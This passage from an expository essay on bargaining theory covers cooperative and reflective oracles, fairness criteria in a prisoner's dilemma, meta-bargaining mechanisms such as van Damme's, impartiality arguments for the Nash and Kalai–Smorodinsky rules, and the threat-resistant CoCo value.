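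In the second example, both players want more than an equal share. Carol thinks that she should cooperate 90% of the time while Dave always cooperates, which would give her 1.1 and Dave 0.8. She will accept less, but as in Yudkowsky's descending list of deals, Dave must then lose something too. For every unit by which she falls short of 1.1, his payoff must be at least 0.1 below 0.8:

Dave's payoff ≤ 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − Carol's payoff)

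In terms of actions, this means p is at most about 0.33 + 0.57q. Dave has the same standard with the roles reversed. The two fair sets overlap in a kite-shaped region whose best point gives both players the same payoff u, where u = 0.69 + 0.1u. Each therefore gets 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Most of the loss comes from the size of the claims, since each player would still get only 0.8 with no penalty, as in Armstrong's variant.

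The third example pairs Carol's standard from the first example with a Dave who always cooperates and considers any outcome in which he cooperates fair, so his fair set is q = 1. Carol has no objection to any of these outcomes, since p can't be greater than 1, so the procedure has to choose her probability of cooperating. The payoffs are (2 − p, 2p − 1), which range from (2, −1) if she defects to (1, 1) if she cooperates. Moving along this range helps one player and hurts the other, so all these outcomes are Pareto optimal and the choice is arbitrary. Dave could get as much as 1 or as little as −1, which is worse for him than mutual defection.

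### What the oracle contributes

Players can respond to each other's probabilities only if each knows what the other will do while the other is still working out its own response. If Carol and Dave are programs and each simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem by introducing an idealised device that programs can consult about one another, even when the programs they ask about also consult it.

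A program can query a reflective oracle about whether some program outputs 1 with a probability greater than a threshold such as 0.5. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer at random. This exception prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, so a random answer is allowed.

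Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such oracles exist and that agents who use one to maximise their own payoffs play a Nash equilibrium. They also proved that every Nash equilibrium of a game can be reached this way with some reflective oracle, so when a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other. It also shows that a computer can approximate the resulting strategies as closely as desired, although it can't calculate how close it has come at any given stage.

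The same freedom arises with fairness. Suppose Carol and Dave each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does. An oracle can correctly report either that both always cooperate or that both always defect, because they will act as it reports. In a comment on *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant recalls that the project began as a search for an agent that would cooperate with a copy of itself under every reflective oracle, but would never be exploited even slightly. The first requirement alone is easy to meet. If an agent cooperates slightly more often than its opponent, two copies of it push each other up to full cooperation. But such an agent sometimes cooperates with an opponent who always defects, and so it is exploited.

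Garrabrant and colleagues instead restricted the choice of oracle. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that selects a Pareto optimum from the outcomes consistent with the players' programs. It doesn't override any program or report anything false. In the introduction to *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant writes that the oracle "takes care of the rest", meaning that it finds an outcome compatible with everyone's criterion and avoids needlessly bad ones. The programs must already contain the criteria.

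The oracle also needs a specification of whose utilities count. A reflective oracle serves every possible program, and for each program's utility function, another program has the opposite one. *Cooperative Oracles* illustrates the problem by adding a bystander to the first example. The bystander has no actions, and its utility is minus the sum of Carol's and Dave's. Any change that raises the pair's total utility lowers the bystander's, so every outcome with p = q becomes a Pareto optimum, including mutual defection.

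To exclude the bystander, each player specifies the players on whom its utility and fair set depend. The procedure starts with a group whose members depend only on each other, finds a Pareto optimum for that group, holds the group's actions fixed, and moves on to the players who depend on them. Carol and Dave don't depend on the bystander, so the procedure settles their game first and they both cooperate. Garrabrant calls the result a stratified Pareto optimum. At such an optimum, changing only the actions of a player and of those who depend on it cannot benefit that player without harming someone on whom it depends. With infinitely many players, a stratified Pareto optimum may not exist, so he uses limits of stratified optima instead.

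This solution is fragile because dependence is all or nothing. A commenter imagined that the bystander must choose whether to give Carol or Dave a ten-billionth of a unit of utility. Both now depend on the bystander, so mutual defection counts as optimal again, even though they have practically no reason to care about the bystander's choice. Garrabrant agreed and said he and his colleagues had not found a better definition of dependence. He later stopped writing the series because a coauthor planned a formal paper. When DiGiovanni asked about it some years later, Garrabrant said he didn't intend to return to the subject.

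Players may not need an oracle. *Distributed Cooperation* divides the possible outcomes into small cells, which the players eliminate in rounds until one is left. Each player ranks the cells by its own utility at their centres, and ranks one cell above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. In each round, a random number generator distributes the eliminated cells among the players. The players must choose Kakutani maps that exclude their assigned cells, and may also exclude cells from the bottom of their own rankings. While at least two cells remain, some assignment lets a player eliminate another cell. The last cell must be a Pareto optimum among the cells, because every player would have ranked any improvement above it and so eliminated the improvement later.

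A commenter found a flaw in this guarantee. Suppose the centre of the final cell gives three players (2, 2, 3) and the centre of another cell gives them (100, 100, 2.9999999). The final cell is Pareto optimal among the centres, but very close to the other centre there may be an outcome worth (100, 100, 3), which is much better for two players and no worse for the third. Making the cells smaller doesn't reliably help. The post's author accepted the point and proposed aiming for a weaker guarantee, that no outcome improves on the final one for everybody by more than a small amount. The outcome also depends partly on chance, because the random assignment determines which players can eliminate the cells they like least.

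### How much the individual still has to decide

Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a bargaining rule before using Garrabrant's procedure. Each player can write a criterion without knowing the others', and the criteria are provably compatible. No player gets an outcome it classified as exploitation. If one player has a strange idea of fairness, the others may get less, but the procedure still works.

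But this protection is only as good as the criterion used, and the Kakutani conditions allow almost any criterion. For example, a player could use the rule "choose whatever maximises my payoff given what the others do". If everyone used it, the mutually fair outcomes would be the Nash equilibria, so Carol and Dave would both defect. A player could also count any outcome in which it ever cooperates as exploitation.

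The table shows how four criteria for Carol perform in her game with Dave. Where the table gives a range, every outcome in it is Pareto optimal, so the procedure has to pick one arbitrarily.

| Carol's criterion | Dave has the same criterion | Dave always cooperates | Dave always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never cooperates (p = 0) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Dave gets no more than she does (p ≤ q) | (1, 1) | (2, −1) to (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
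| She claims 1.1, with a penalty of 0.1 (second example) | (0.77, 0.77) | (2, −1) to (1.1, 0.8) | (0, 0) to (−0.33, 0.66) |
| She gets no less than under mutual defection (p ≤ 2q) | (0, 1.5) to (1.5, 0) | (2, −1) to (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Under the criterion from the second example, Carol is willing to cooperate up to 33% of the time even if Dave never does, because this gives him only 0.66, below the 0.8 she thinks he deserves. But it leaves her with −0.33, so she does worse than under mutual defection while Dave does better. Yudkowsky's second condition for unexploitability forbids this. Carol can fix the problem by also requiring p ≤ 2q, which keeps her payoff from falling below 0. Her fair set remains valid, and the outcome against a player with the same criterion is still (0.77, 0.77). However, she has to notice the problem herself, since the procedure accepts both versions.

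The last row shows the opposite difficulty. If both players ask only to do no worse than under mutual defection, the procedure rules out no Pareto optimum that either could reasonably have wanted. The remaining outcomes range from Dave getting the whole gain from cooperation to Carol getting all of it. The players therefore face the same bargaining problem as before, and the arbitrary choice of a Pareto optimum has to settle it.

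One commenter on *Cooperative Oracles* asked whether players could give outcomes degrees of fairness instead of accepting or rejecting them. Garrabrant didn't see how, and thought the closest equivalent was for players to choose at random between several fair sets, which he didn't expect to achieve anything. Another commenter suggested applying the players' ideas of fairness again to the remaining Pareto optima, and repeating this until nothing changes. Garrabrant replied that players can exclude outcomes in the original game because each controls its own actions, but that this is no longer true once the choice is limited to the Pareto frontier. For example, if Carol and Dave are at (1, 1), Carol can't move them to another point near the middle of the range where Dave gains, because only Dave's probability affects the payoffs along that part of the frontier.

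A player can avoid some of this uncertainty by also refusing to exploit others. If Carol accepts only outcomes with p = q, she cooperates fully with a Dave who always cooperates, and the outcome is (1, 1) without any arbitrary choice. But she gives up the chance of getting as much as 2. Whether she should do so depends on what fairness requires of her, and the mathematics works equally well either way.

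Greedy criteria cause losses instead of uncertainty. If both players keep the penalty of 0.1 but raise their claims from 1.1 to 1.2, each gets 0.53. With claims of 1.3 each gets 0.30, and with claims of 1.4 only 0.07. Each outcome is Pareto optimal within the overlap of the fair sets, but far below the (1, 1) the players could have had.

Whether such greedy claims benefit a player depends on whom the player expects to meet. A comment on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* had already described bargaining as intersecting two regions of acceptable deals, and considered a population in which most agents insist on a fair split N while a few would accept a worse one, N′. If an agent loses nothing by claiming N′ against the majority, a single agent who accepts it gives everyone else a reason to claim it. When two agents who claim N′ then meet,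 they destroy a large amount of value.

Carol's game shows how large the temptation can be. Suppose most opponents consider (1, 1) fair and use a penalty of 0.1. If Carol claims (1.1, 0.8) against them, with the same penalty, she gets 0.98 and her opponent gets 0.79. She loses only 0.02 by making this claim, while her opponent loses 0.21. Suppose also that some opponents would concede the 1.1, but would have settled for (1, 1) if she hadn't asked for more. She gains 0.1 from each of these, so the greedy claim raises her average payoff if they make up more than 17.5% of the population. If the majority used no penalty, any number of conceding opponents would be enough.

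Carol therefore cannot solve the individual problem by introspection alone. She can write her criterion privately, but how well it serves her depends on the criteria that others have written, and they have the same reason to anticipate hers. This makes the choice of a criterion a game between the players, which is a large part of what Garrabrant left open.

### What a good criterion has to do

The examples suggest four demands by which to judge any proposed criterion.

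**A player's criterion must be satisfiable against any opponent.** Whatever the others do, the player needs a response it considers acceptable, and its set of acceptable responses must not change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. Otherwise the existence proof fails. Carol's criterion "Dave gets no more than I do" meets this requirement in the prisoner's dilemma because she can always defect. In a game where she had no action that kept his payoff at or below hers, the same criterion would not define a valid fair set.

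**It must not depend on the scale of anyone's utility.** Suppose Carol and Dave both judge fairness by comparing their payoffs, and someone doubles all of Dave's utilities. Equality then requires p = 0.8q, and the best outcome that both accept gives Carol 1.2 and Dave 0.6 in the original units, instead of 1 each. Carol could state her criterion as p ≤ q, which doesn't mention utilities, but matching Dave's probability of cooperating looks fair only because the game is symmetric. If cooperating were ten times as burdensome for Dave as for Carol, she would need another way to define an equal contribution.

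**A fairness criterion must not reward threats or skewed claims.** An opponent who demands more than its fair share should do worse than one who doesn't. If Dave insists on cooperating at most three quarters as often as Carol, her criterion p ≤ q leads both to defect, and he gets 0 instead of 1. The criterion p ≤ 2q fails because Dave would get at least 1.25. Threats are harder to handle if a criterion measures Carol's gain from the disagreement point, because Dave may be able to make that point worse for her and then describe a smaller payoff as fair.

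**Two players who hold the same criterion must lose little when they meet.** The greedy claims of 1.4 fail this test badly. Losses must also stay small when both players apply the criterion honestly but reach slightly different answers, for instance because they disagree about the value of an outcome. Meeting this demand makes it harder to meet the previous one, as the choice of a penalty for Carol showed.

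## Choosing which bargaining rule to put forward

Alice's easiest way to get a fairness criterion is to adopt an existing bargaining rule and count whatever outcome it picks as fair. But she still has to choose the rule, and in her problem with Bob her payoff ranges from 6.7 under the egalitarian rule to 20 under the utilitarian rule. Bob ranks the four rules in the opposite order.

Economists call this situation meta-bargaining. Each agent puts forward a bargaining rule, and a mechanism turns the two rules into an outcome. If some rule were always the best one to put forward, Alice could adopt it without first working out what fairness is. Van Damme (1986) argues in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* that the Nash rule has this property.

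### Van Damme's mechanism

The mechanism works in rounds:

1. Each player names a rule.
2. Each player claims the payoff that its own rule gives it.
3. The mechanism removes every outcome that gives a player more than it claimed.
4. The players apply the same two rules to the remaining outcomes, and the process repeats.

Suppose Alice names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Bob names the Nash rule. Alice claims 11.11 and Bob claims 5. They can't both have what they claim, because Alice can get at most 10 if Bob gets 5. The mechanism removes the outcomes worth more than 11.11 to Alice or more than 5 to Bob. This lowers Alice's aspiration, the most she could get, from 20 to 11.11, and Bob's from 8 to 5.

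The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both players the same fraction of their aspirations. Alice's aspiration has fallen by 44% and Bob's by 37.5%, so the rule now gives her less, 10.53. The Nash rule still picks (10, 5), because that outcome is still available and has the largest product.

| Round | Alice's aspiration | Bob's aspiration | Alice's claim | Bob's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 11.11 | 5 |
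| 2 | 11.11 | 5 | 10.53 | 5 |
| 3 | 10.53 | 5 | 10.26 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.26 | 5 | 10.13 | 5 |

If Alice claims a in one round, she claims 1/(0.05 + 0.5/a) in the next. The difference between 1/a and 1/10 halves each round, so her claim tends to 10. The outcome therefore tends to (10, 5), the same outcome the Nash rule picked at the start.

Bob's claim stays at 5 because the Nash rule satisfies contraction independence, which means that removing outcomes it didn't choose doesn't change its choice. As long as Bob claims 5, Alice can't get more than 10, whichever rule she names. Similarly, if Alice names the Nash rule, her claim stays at 10 and Bob can't get more than 5. So if both name the Nash rule, neither can gain by switching. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule isn't stable in this way, because if both players named it, they would get (11.1, 4.4), and Bob could raise his payoff to 5 by naming the Nash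 rule instead.

Van Damme lets the players name only rules that are Pareto optimal, symmetric, scale invariant and risk-sensitive. A rule is risk-sensitive if a player never loses when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Van Damme proved that, within this class, only the Nash rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. He also proved that the outcomes picked by the permitted rules form a closed and connected set. On a frontier like Alice and Bob's, this set is an unbroken stretch that includes its endpoints, so a player can claim any outcome in it by choosing a suitable rule.

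### How much the result assumes

The restriction on rules matters a great deal. The egalitarian rule also satisfies contraction independence, but van Damme excludes it because it isn't scale-invariant. Suppose he allowed it, and players whose claims never became compatible got their disagreement payoffs. If both named the egalitarian rule, each would get 6.7. If Alice then switched to the Nash rule, she would claim 10 and Bob would claim 6.7 in every round. She would end up with 0, so she has no reason to switch. Similarly, the players could be stuck with the utilitarian outcome (20, 0), since Bob couldn't gain by naming another rule.

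Scale invariance is a reasonable requirement for agents whose utilities have no common scale. Contraction independence is more controversial, and much of the argument here depends on it. The mechanism repeatedly removes outcomes and applies the rules again, which gives an advantage to a player whose rule is unaffected by such removals. Anyone who shares Luce and Raiffa's doubts about ignoring removals could reasonably object to the mechanism too.

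Even if Alice accepts the mechanism, naming the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in this problem is never worse for her than naming the Nash rule, and is sometimes better. If Bob names the Nash rule, she gets 10 whichever of the two rules she names. If Bob names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, she gets 11.1 by agreeing with him but only 10 by naming the Nash rule. Even a few accommodating opponents therefore make the larger claim worthwhile, as they do with a fairness criterion that carries no penalty.

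Van Damme's result is more useful to an agent that has to choose one rule for all problems before it knows whether it will be in Alice's position or Bob's. In Bob's position, naming the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule against an opponent who names the Nash rule would leave it 0.6 worse off. If every opponent names the Nash rule, no other permitted rule ever does better than the Nash rule, and some do worse.

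The mechanism can also be inefficient, leaving the players below the Pareto frontier. If Alice names the Nash rule and Bob names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, she claims 10 and he claims 4.4. These claims are compatible, so the players get (10, 4.4), although (10, 5) was available. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out this problem in *A note on van Damme's mechanism* and proposes a modified mechanism that avoids it and supports the same conclusions. The example shows why such a repair is possible. If the players split what is left over so that each gained half of the most it could still gain, they would get about (10.6, 4.7), but Bob would still do better by naming the Nash rule and getting 5.

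### Raising the disagreement point instead

In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, Anbarci and Yi (1992) propose the Minimal Agreement Procedure, which raises the disagreement point instead of removing the outcomes that are too good for one player. If both proposed rules give Alice at least 10, the players have in effect agreed that she should get at least 10, and they can bargain over the rest.

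The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (11.11, 4.44) and the Nash outcome is (10, 5). The new disagreement point gives each player the smaller of their two payoffs, which is 10 for Alice and 4.44 for Bob. The outcomes that improve on it form a small triangle, in which Alice can gain at most 1.11 and Bob at most 0.56. In such a triangle, every rule that is Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant gives each player half of their maximum gain. Both rules therefore select the same outcome, about (10.56, 4.72), and the procedure ends there.

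The table compares the two mechanisms for each pair of rules. It gives the limit where a mechanism needs infinitely many rounds.

| Alice names | Bob names | Van Damme's mechanism | Anbarci and Yi's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | (10, 5) | (10, 5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | (10, 5) | (10.6, 4.7) |
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (10, 4.4) | (10.6, 4.7) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (11.1, 4.4) | (11.1, 4.4) |

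In Anbarci and Yi's procedure, Alice always does better by naming the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and Bob always does better by naming the Nash rule, so they name different rules.

If players could also name rules outside van Damme's class, the procedure would reward naming a rule whose choice stays the same when the disagreement point moves. Suppose Alice names the utilitarian rule and Bob the egalitarian rule. The rules first pick (20, 0) and (6.7, 6.7), so the disagreement point moves to (6.7, 0). The utilitarian rule ignores the disagreement point and still picks (20, 0). The egalitarian rule gives both players equal gains from (6.7, 0), so it now picks (11.1, 4.4), and the disagreement point moves to (11.1, 0). As this repeats, Alice's guaranteed payoff rises towards 20 while Bob's stays at 0. Van Damme's mechanism also rewards a rule whose choice stays the same, but there it has to stay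 the same when outcomes are removed.

### Other mechanisms and the rules they favour

A small change to van Damme's mechanism can change which rule wins. In 1988, Youngsub Chun proposed a variant under which only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is optimal in van Damme's sense. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, altered Chun's mechanism and found that only the egalitarian rule was then an equilibrium in every problem. Chun's mechanism also fails Pareto optimality. Naeve-Steinweg (2002), in *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, fixed this with a different change that left the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as the winner.

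In *The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997), each player names a bargaining rule. The players average the outcomes picked by their two rules, treat that average as a new disagreement point, and repeat the process. Each player has a single dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other does, which is to name its own "dictatorial" rule. This rule gives that player the most it could get and leaves the other with its disagreement payoff.

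For Alice and Bob, the dictatorial outcomes are (20, 0) and (0, 8), with an average of (10, 4). From there, Alice could get at most 12 and Bob at most 5. The average of (12, 4) and (10, 5) is (11, 4.5), which lies on the frontier, so the process stops. The resulting rule is the discrete Raiffa solution. It gives a fairly moderate division even though both players made the most extreme claims they could. But if Bob had sincerely named the Nash rule while Alice named her dictatorial one, the first average would have been (15, 2.5), and he would have lost almost half of his payoff. An agent in this mechanism therefore shouldn't choose which rule to name based on which one it considers fair.

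The Vienna economist Peitler arrives at a different rule. One of his axioms requires that an agent never be strictly better or worse off from choosing at random between different actions. Together, his axioms exclude both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules and single out the relative utilitarian rule, which rescales each agent's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its aspiration and then maximises the sum. For Alice and Bob, this gives (4, 8), Bob's favourite point on the frontier. Peitler also describes a game in which self-interested players reach the relative utilitarian outcome.

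| Source of the mechanism | Rule it supports | Outcome for Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme | Nash | (10, 5) |
| Chun | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (11.1, 4.4) |
| Naeve-Steinweg, modifying Chun | Egalitarian | (6.7, 6.7) |
| Naeve-Steinweg, averaging | Discrete Raiffa | (11, 4.5) |
| Peitler | Relative utilitarian | (4, 8) |

Mechanism designers are still adding to this list. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) describes a mechanism in which two players take turns proposing sets of alternatives from which the other must choose. The equilibrium is an efficient compromise, but it is based on a common way of turning both players' preferences into numbers, which agents without a common utility scale lack.

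The Nash rule does have support beyond van Damme's original mechanism. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, Trockel (2002) constructed a meta-bargaining game that justifies the Nash rule for any number of players, even when they may name any rule at all. This answers the worry that van Damme got his result only by excluding awkward rules, but Trockel had to construct a different game to do it. His *Unique Nash Implementation for a Class of Bargaining Solutions* describes a general method for building games whose only equilibrium gives the outcome of a chosen rule, and the rules it covers include the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If a theorist can start with a rule and build a game that supports it, the game's existence is weak evidence that the rule is right.

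People's behaviour in experiments also depends on the mechanism. *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims* (Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti, 2009) studied the division of a sum too small to cover everyone's claims, as in a bankruptcy. If $100 is available for claims of $60 and $90, dividing it equally gives $50 each, dividing it in proportion to the claims gives $40 and $60, and making both claimants lose the same amount gives $35 and $65. Three of the experimental games each had a different one of these rules as the only equilibrium, and participants easily converged on that rule. In a fourth game, any rule would do as long as everybody chose the same one, and participants overwhelmingly chose the proportional rule. The experiments tested money claims, not bargaining over utilities, but participants seem to have chosen rules strategically whenever they had a reason to.

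### Who chooses the mechanism

If Alice and Bob were already committed to van Damme's mechanism, his theorem would settle Alice's problem. Otherwise they have to choose a mechanism, and they disagree about mechanisms for the same reason they disagreed about rules. Of the mechanisms in the table, Chun's gives Alice the most and Peitler's gives Bob the most. They could bargain over which to use, but they would need a procedure for that too, and so on without end.

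Alice and Bob could use a bargaining rule to choose the mechanism. Suppose they have to choose among the five outcomes in the table, or a lottery over them. The Nash rule picks (10, 5), so it selects van Damme's mechanism. The egalitarian rule picks (6.7, 6.7), the outcome of the mechanism that supports it. Both rules satisfy contraction independence, so each picks the same outcome from the short list as from the original problem. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks a lottery worth about (8.2, 5.9), which differs from its outcome in the original problem. The relative utilitarian rule picks (11.1, 4.4), so an agent that holds it should prefer Chun's mechanism to Peitler's. Requiring a rule to select its own mechanism would eliminate some candidates, but it would leave at least the Nash and egalitarian rules, which give Alice 10 and 6.7 respectively.

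Some economists take the players' rules as sincere convictions and ask how to combine them fairly. *A mechanism for meta-bargaining problems* (Marco Gil, Peris Ferrando and Subiza Martínez, 1995) proposes a mechanism that finds a compromise between two agents' notions of a just outcome. The same economists proposed another mechanism, Unanimous-Concession, in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (2012). One of their examples starts from two egalitarian criteria that mirror each other and arrives at the Nash outcome. This approach resembles Garrabrant's, since each agent supplies a view of fairness and the mechanism combines them. They defend both mechanisms with axioms, as Nash defended his rule. But agents who disagree about the axioms for a fair outcome may well disagree about the axioms for a fair compromise too.

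An arbitrator could stop the regress by imposing a mechanism or by choosing a rule directly. Vartiainen (2007) notes that Border and Segal's 1997 theory of an arbitrator's preferences over bargaining rules supports the Nash rule. But Alice and Bob have no arbitrator. Tatur offers a more modest response. He derives bargaining norms from the cost of maintaining them, and for people who can't or won't specify the technology that determines these costs, he derives sets of outcomes instead of a single one.

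Yudkowsky's method of descending lists is also a mechanism, but it makes any shared standard stable, so it doesn't favour the Nash rule. If Alice and Bob both adopt the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Bob gains nothing by switching to the Nash rule, whereas the same switch would raise his payoff to 5 under van Damme's mechanism. Van Damme's theorem therefore gives Alice no particular reason to choose the Nash rule if both agents use Yudkowsky's method to protect themselves.

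### The Nash rule and impartiality

In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti defends the Nash rule in a different way, without a mechanism or any assumption about strategy. He agrees that contraction independence is hard to see as a requirement of fair arbitration, and replaces it with the Suppes–Sen principle, named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen. Under this principle, an arbitrator rejects an outcome if another available outcome would be better for both players, either as it stands or after they exchange payoffs. Exchanging payoffs is allowed because an impartial arbitrator shouldn't care which player gets the larger one. For example, the arbitrator rejects (3, 8) if (9, 4) is available, because exchanging the payoffs in (9, 4) gives (4, 9), which is better for both players.

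The Suppes–Sen principle is weak enough for both egalitarians and utilitarians to accept. But it compares one player's utility with the other's, so the arbitrator needs to know how their scales relate. Mariotti assumes that such comparisons have a true answer that we usually can't discover. If an arbitrator knew that playing the trumpet gives one neighbour twice the benefit that playing the drums gives another, this should affect how much noise each may make. Without this information, the arbitrator can still look for a decision that would respect the principle however the scales relate. Mariotti proved that the Nash rule is the only scale-invariant rule that always selects such a decision.

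The first half of the proof shows that no available outcome is better for both players than the Nash outcome, even after exchanging the payoffs in that outcome. A better outcome would have a larger product of payoffs, and exchanging payoffs doesn't change their product, but the Nash outcome already has the largest product available. Changing the units multiplies every product by the same number, so this holds on any scale.

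The second half shows that every other scale-invariant rule violates the principle on some scale. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does so when Bob's utilities are multiplied by 2.25. Its outcome becomes (11.11, 10), and another point on the frontier, originally (10.1, 4.95), becomes (10.1, 11.14). Exchanging the payoffs at this second point gives (11.14, 10.1), which is better for both players than (11.11, 10). If these were the true units, the arbitrator would have chosen unfairly. Mariotti proves the general case by taking any outcome s with a smaller product than the Nash outcome and finding a point t that has the same product as s but is worse for both players than the Nash outcome. Because the products are equal, some change of units makes t the mirror image of s. In those units, exchanging the payoffs of the Nash outcome gives both players more than s does.

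Unlike Nash's original theorem, the argument works when the attainable set isn't convex, for example because the agents can't or won't use lotteries. Mariotti also shows that an arbitrator who accepts Pareto optimality, symmetry and contraction independence must respect the Suppes–Sen principle in ordinary problems. Anyone who accepts Nash's axioms must therefore accept this form of impartiality, even if they don't intend to compare utilities.

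The weak point in Mariotti's argument is its requirement that a rule satisfy the principle on every possible scale. In Alice and Bob's problem, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome violates the principle only if one unit of Bob's utility counts for between 2 and 2.5 units of Alice's. If Alice has good reason to think the true rate lies outside this range, the argument gives her no reason to abandon the rule in this problem. If she knew the rate exactly, the egalitarian and utilitarian rules would satisfy the principle too.

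A parallel argument favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. In *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, Rachmilevitch (2011) treats equal gains and equal losses as two reasonable standards, so each player should get at least the smaller of the amounts they would receive under each. He proves that, for two players, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only scale-invariant rule that always meets this condition. To see why, suppose we multiply Bob's utilities by 2.5, so that both aspirations are 20. Equal gains, equal losses and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then all give about (11.1, 11.1). The Nash rule gives (10, 12.5), so Alice gets less than she would under either standard.

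Mariotti and Rachmilevitch each take a mild fairness condition, require it to hold however the utilities are scaled, and find that only one rule qualifies. But they end up with different rules, so an agent has to decide which condition matters more. Mariotti's result extends to larger groups, whereas no scale-invariant rule satisfies Rachmilevitch's condition for every number of players. This favours the Nash rule for an agent that wants one criterion for all its dealings, but it gives Alice little help in persuading Bob if only the two of them are bargaining.

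### Two agents with the same rule and different information

Agreeing on a rule doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob will agree on an outcome, because they may disagree about what is attainable. Suppose Bob believes he could get as much as 9, at the point (2, 9), while Alice believes his limit is 8. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Alice thinks (11.1, 4.4) is fair and Bob thinks (10.5, 4.7) is fair, because they disagree about an outcome that neither proposes to choose. Under the Nash rule, both arrive at (10, 5). Whatever its merits as a principle of fairness, contraction independence lets the agents ignore many disputes about outcomes they wouldn't choose anyway.

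Other factual disagreements leave the two sides further apart under the Nash rule. Suppose Alice believes in the new way of working together that would give them (20, 4.5), and Bob doubts that it exists. Their estimates of Alice's fair payoff then differ by 10 under the Nash rule but by only 3.2 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. An agent therefore has a practical reason to adopt the Nash rule if its opponents mostly disagree with it about the extremes, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule if they often disagree with it about promising new opportunities.

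## A criterion that does not reward threats

The classical Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all measure each player's gain from the disagreement point, so a player can benefit by making disagreement worse for the other. Suppose Alice uses the Nash rule, and Bob finds a way to make her lose 8 units if their talks fail, without losing anything himself. They can still reach the same deals, but the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−8, 0), and the Nash outcome moves from (10, 5) to (6, 7). Bob gains 2 units without having to carry out the threat, and a more harmful threat would gain him more. If others know that an agent uses such a rule, they have a reason to invent threats, meaning actions that are useless or harmful to whoever takes them and that serve only to extract concessions.

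### The cooperative-competitive value

Nash built threats into his theory in 1953. In his extended model, each player first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement. These two threats determine the disagreement point, and his bargaining rule then picks the deal. With transferable utility, the result is simple. Let T be the largest total the players can reach, and let t₁ and t₂ be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. They split the remaining gain evenly, so player 1 gets

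t₁ + (T − t₁ − t₂)/2 = T/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2

A threat that costs player 2 an extra dollar is therefore worth as much to player 1 as one that earns player 1 an extra dollar. Each player picks the threat that makes the difference between the two payoffs most favourable to itself. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and every such game has a definite value that each side can secure by playing well.

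Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, pointed out that the theories of Nash, Raiffa and Selten all give this same answer once players can pay each other. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. If A and B are the two players' payoffs for each combination of moves, player 1's CoCo value is

max (A + B)/2 + maximin (A − B)/2

The first term is half of the largest total. The second is half of the lead that player 1 can secure when each player tries only to outscore the other. Player 2 gets the rest of the total.

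Suppose Bob alone decides what happens, and Alice can only pay him. With Alice's payoff first, his options are (0, 41) and (30, 30). Bob's CoCo value is half the largest total (60) plus half his biggest lead over Alice (41), which is 30 + 20.5 = 50.5. That leaves Alice with 9.5. If Bob also had the option (−100, 10), he would never choose it for its own sake, since he could have 41 instead. But it would put him 110 ahead of Alice, so his CoCo value would rise to 30 + 55 = 85, and Alice would end up with −25.

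Kalai and Kalai proved that no other value satisfies these five axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the players reach the largest possible total.
- Payoff dominance: a player who gets more than the other in every outcome of the game also has the larger value.
- Shift invariance: adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
- Redundancy invariance: a new option that is equivalent to a random mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
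- Monotonicity in actions: a player never loses by gaining an option.

The CoCo value doesn't reward every threat. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example in which player 1 chooses between payoffs of (2, 2) and (2, 0). The second option hurts player 2 without hurting player 1, and the CoCo value is (3, 1). If the second option would instead give player 1 a huge loss, the CoCo value is (2, 2), because a player can't gain by threatening to hurt itself more than its opponent. A common alternative starts from each player's maximin value and gives (3, 1) in both cases. It is therefore even more open to threats, since it rewards player 1 for a threat that would be ruinous to carry out.

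### Which axiom to give up

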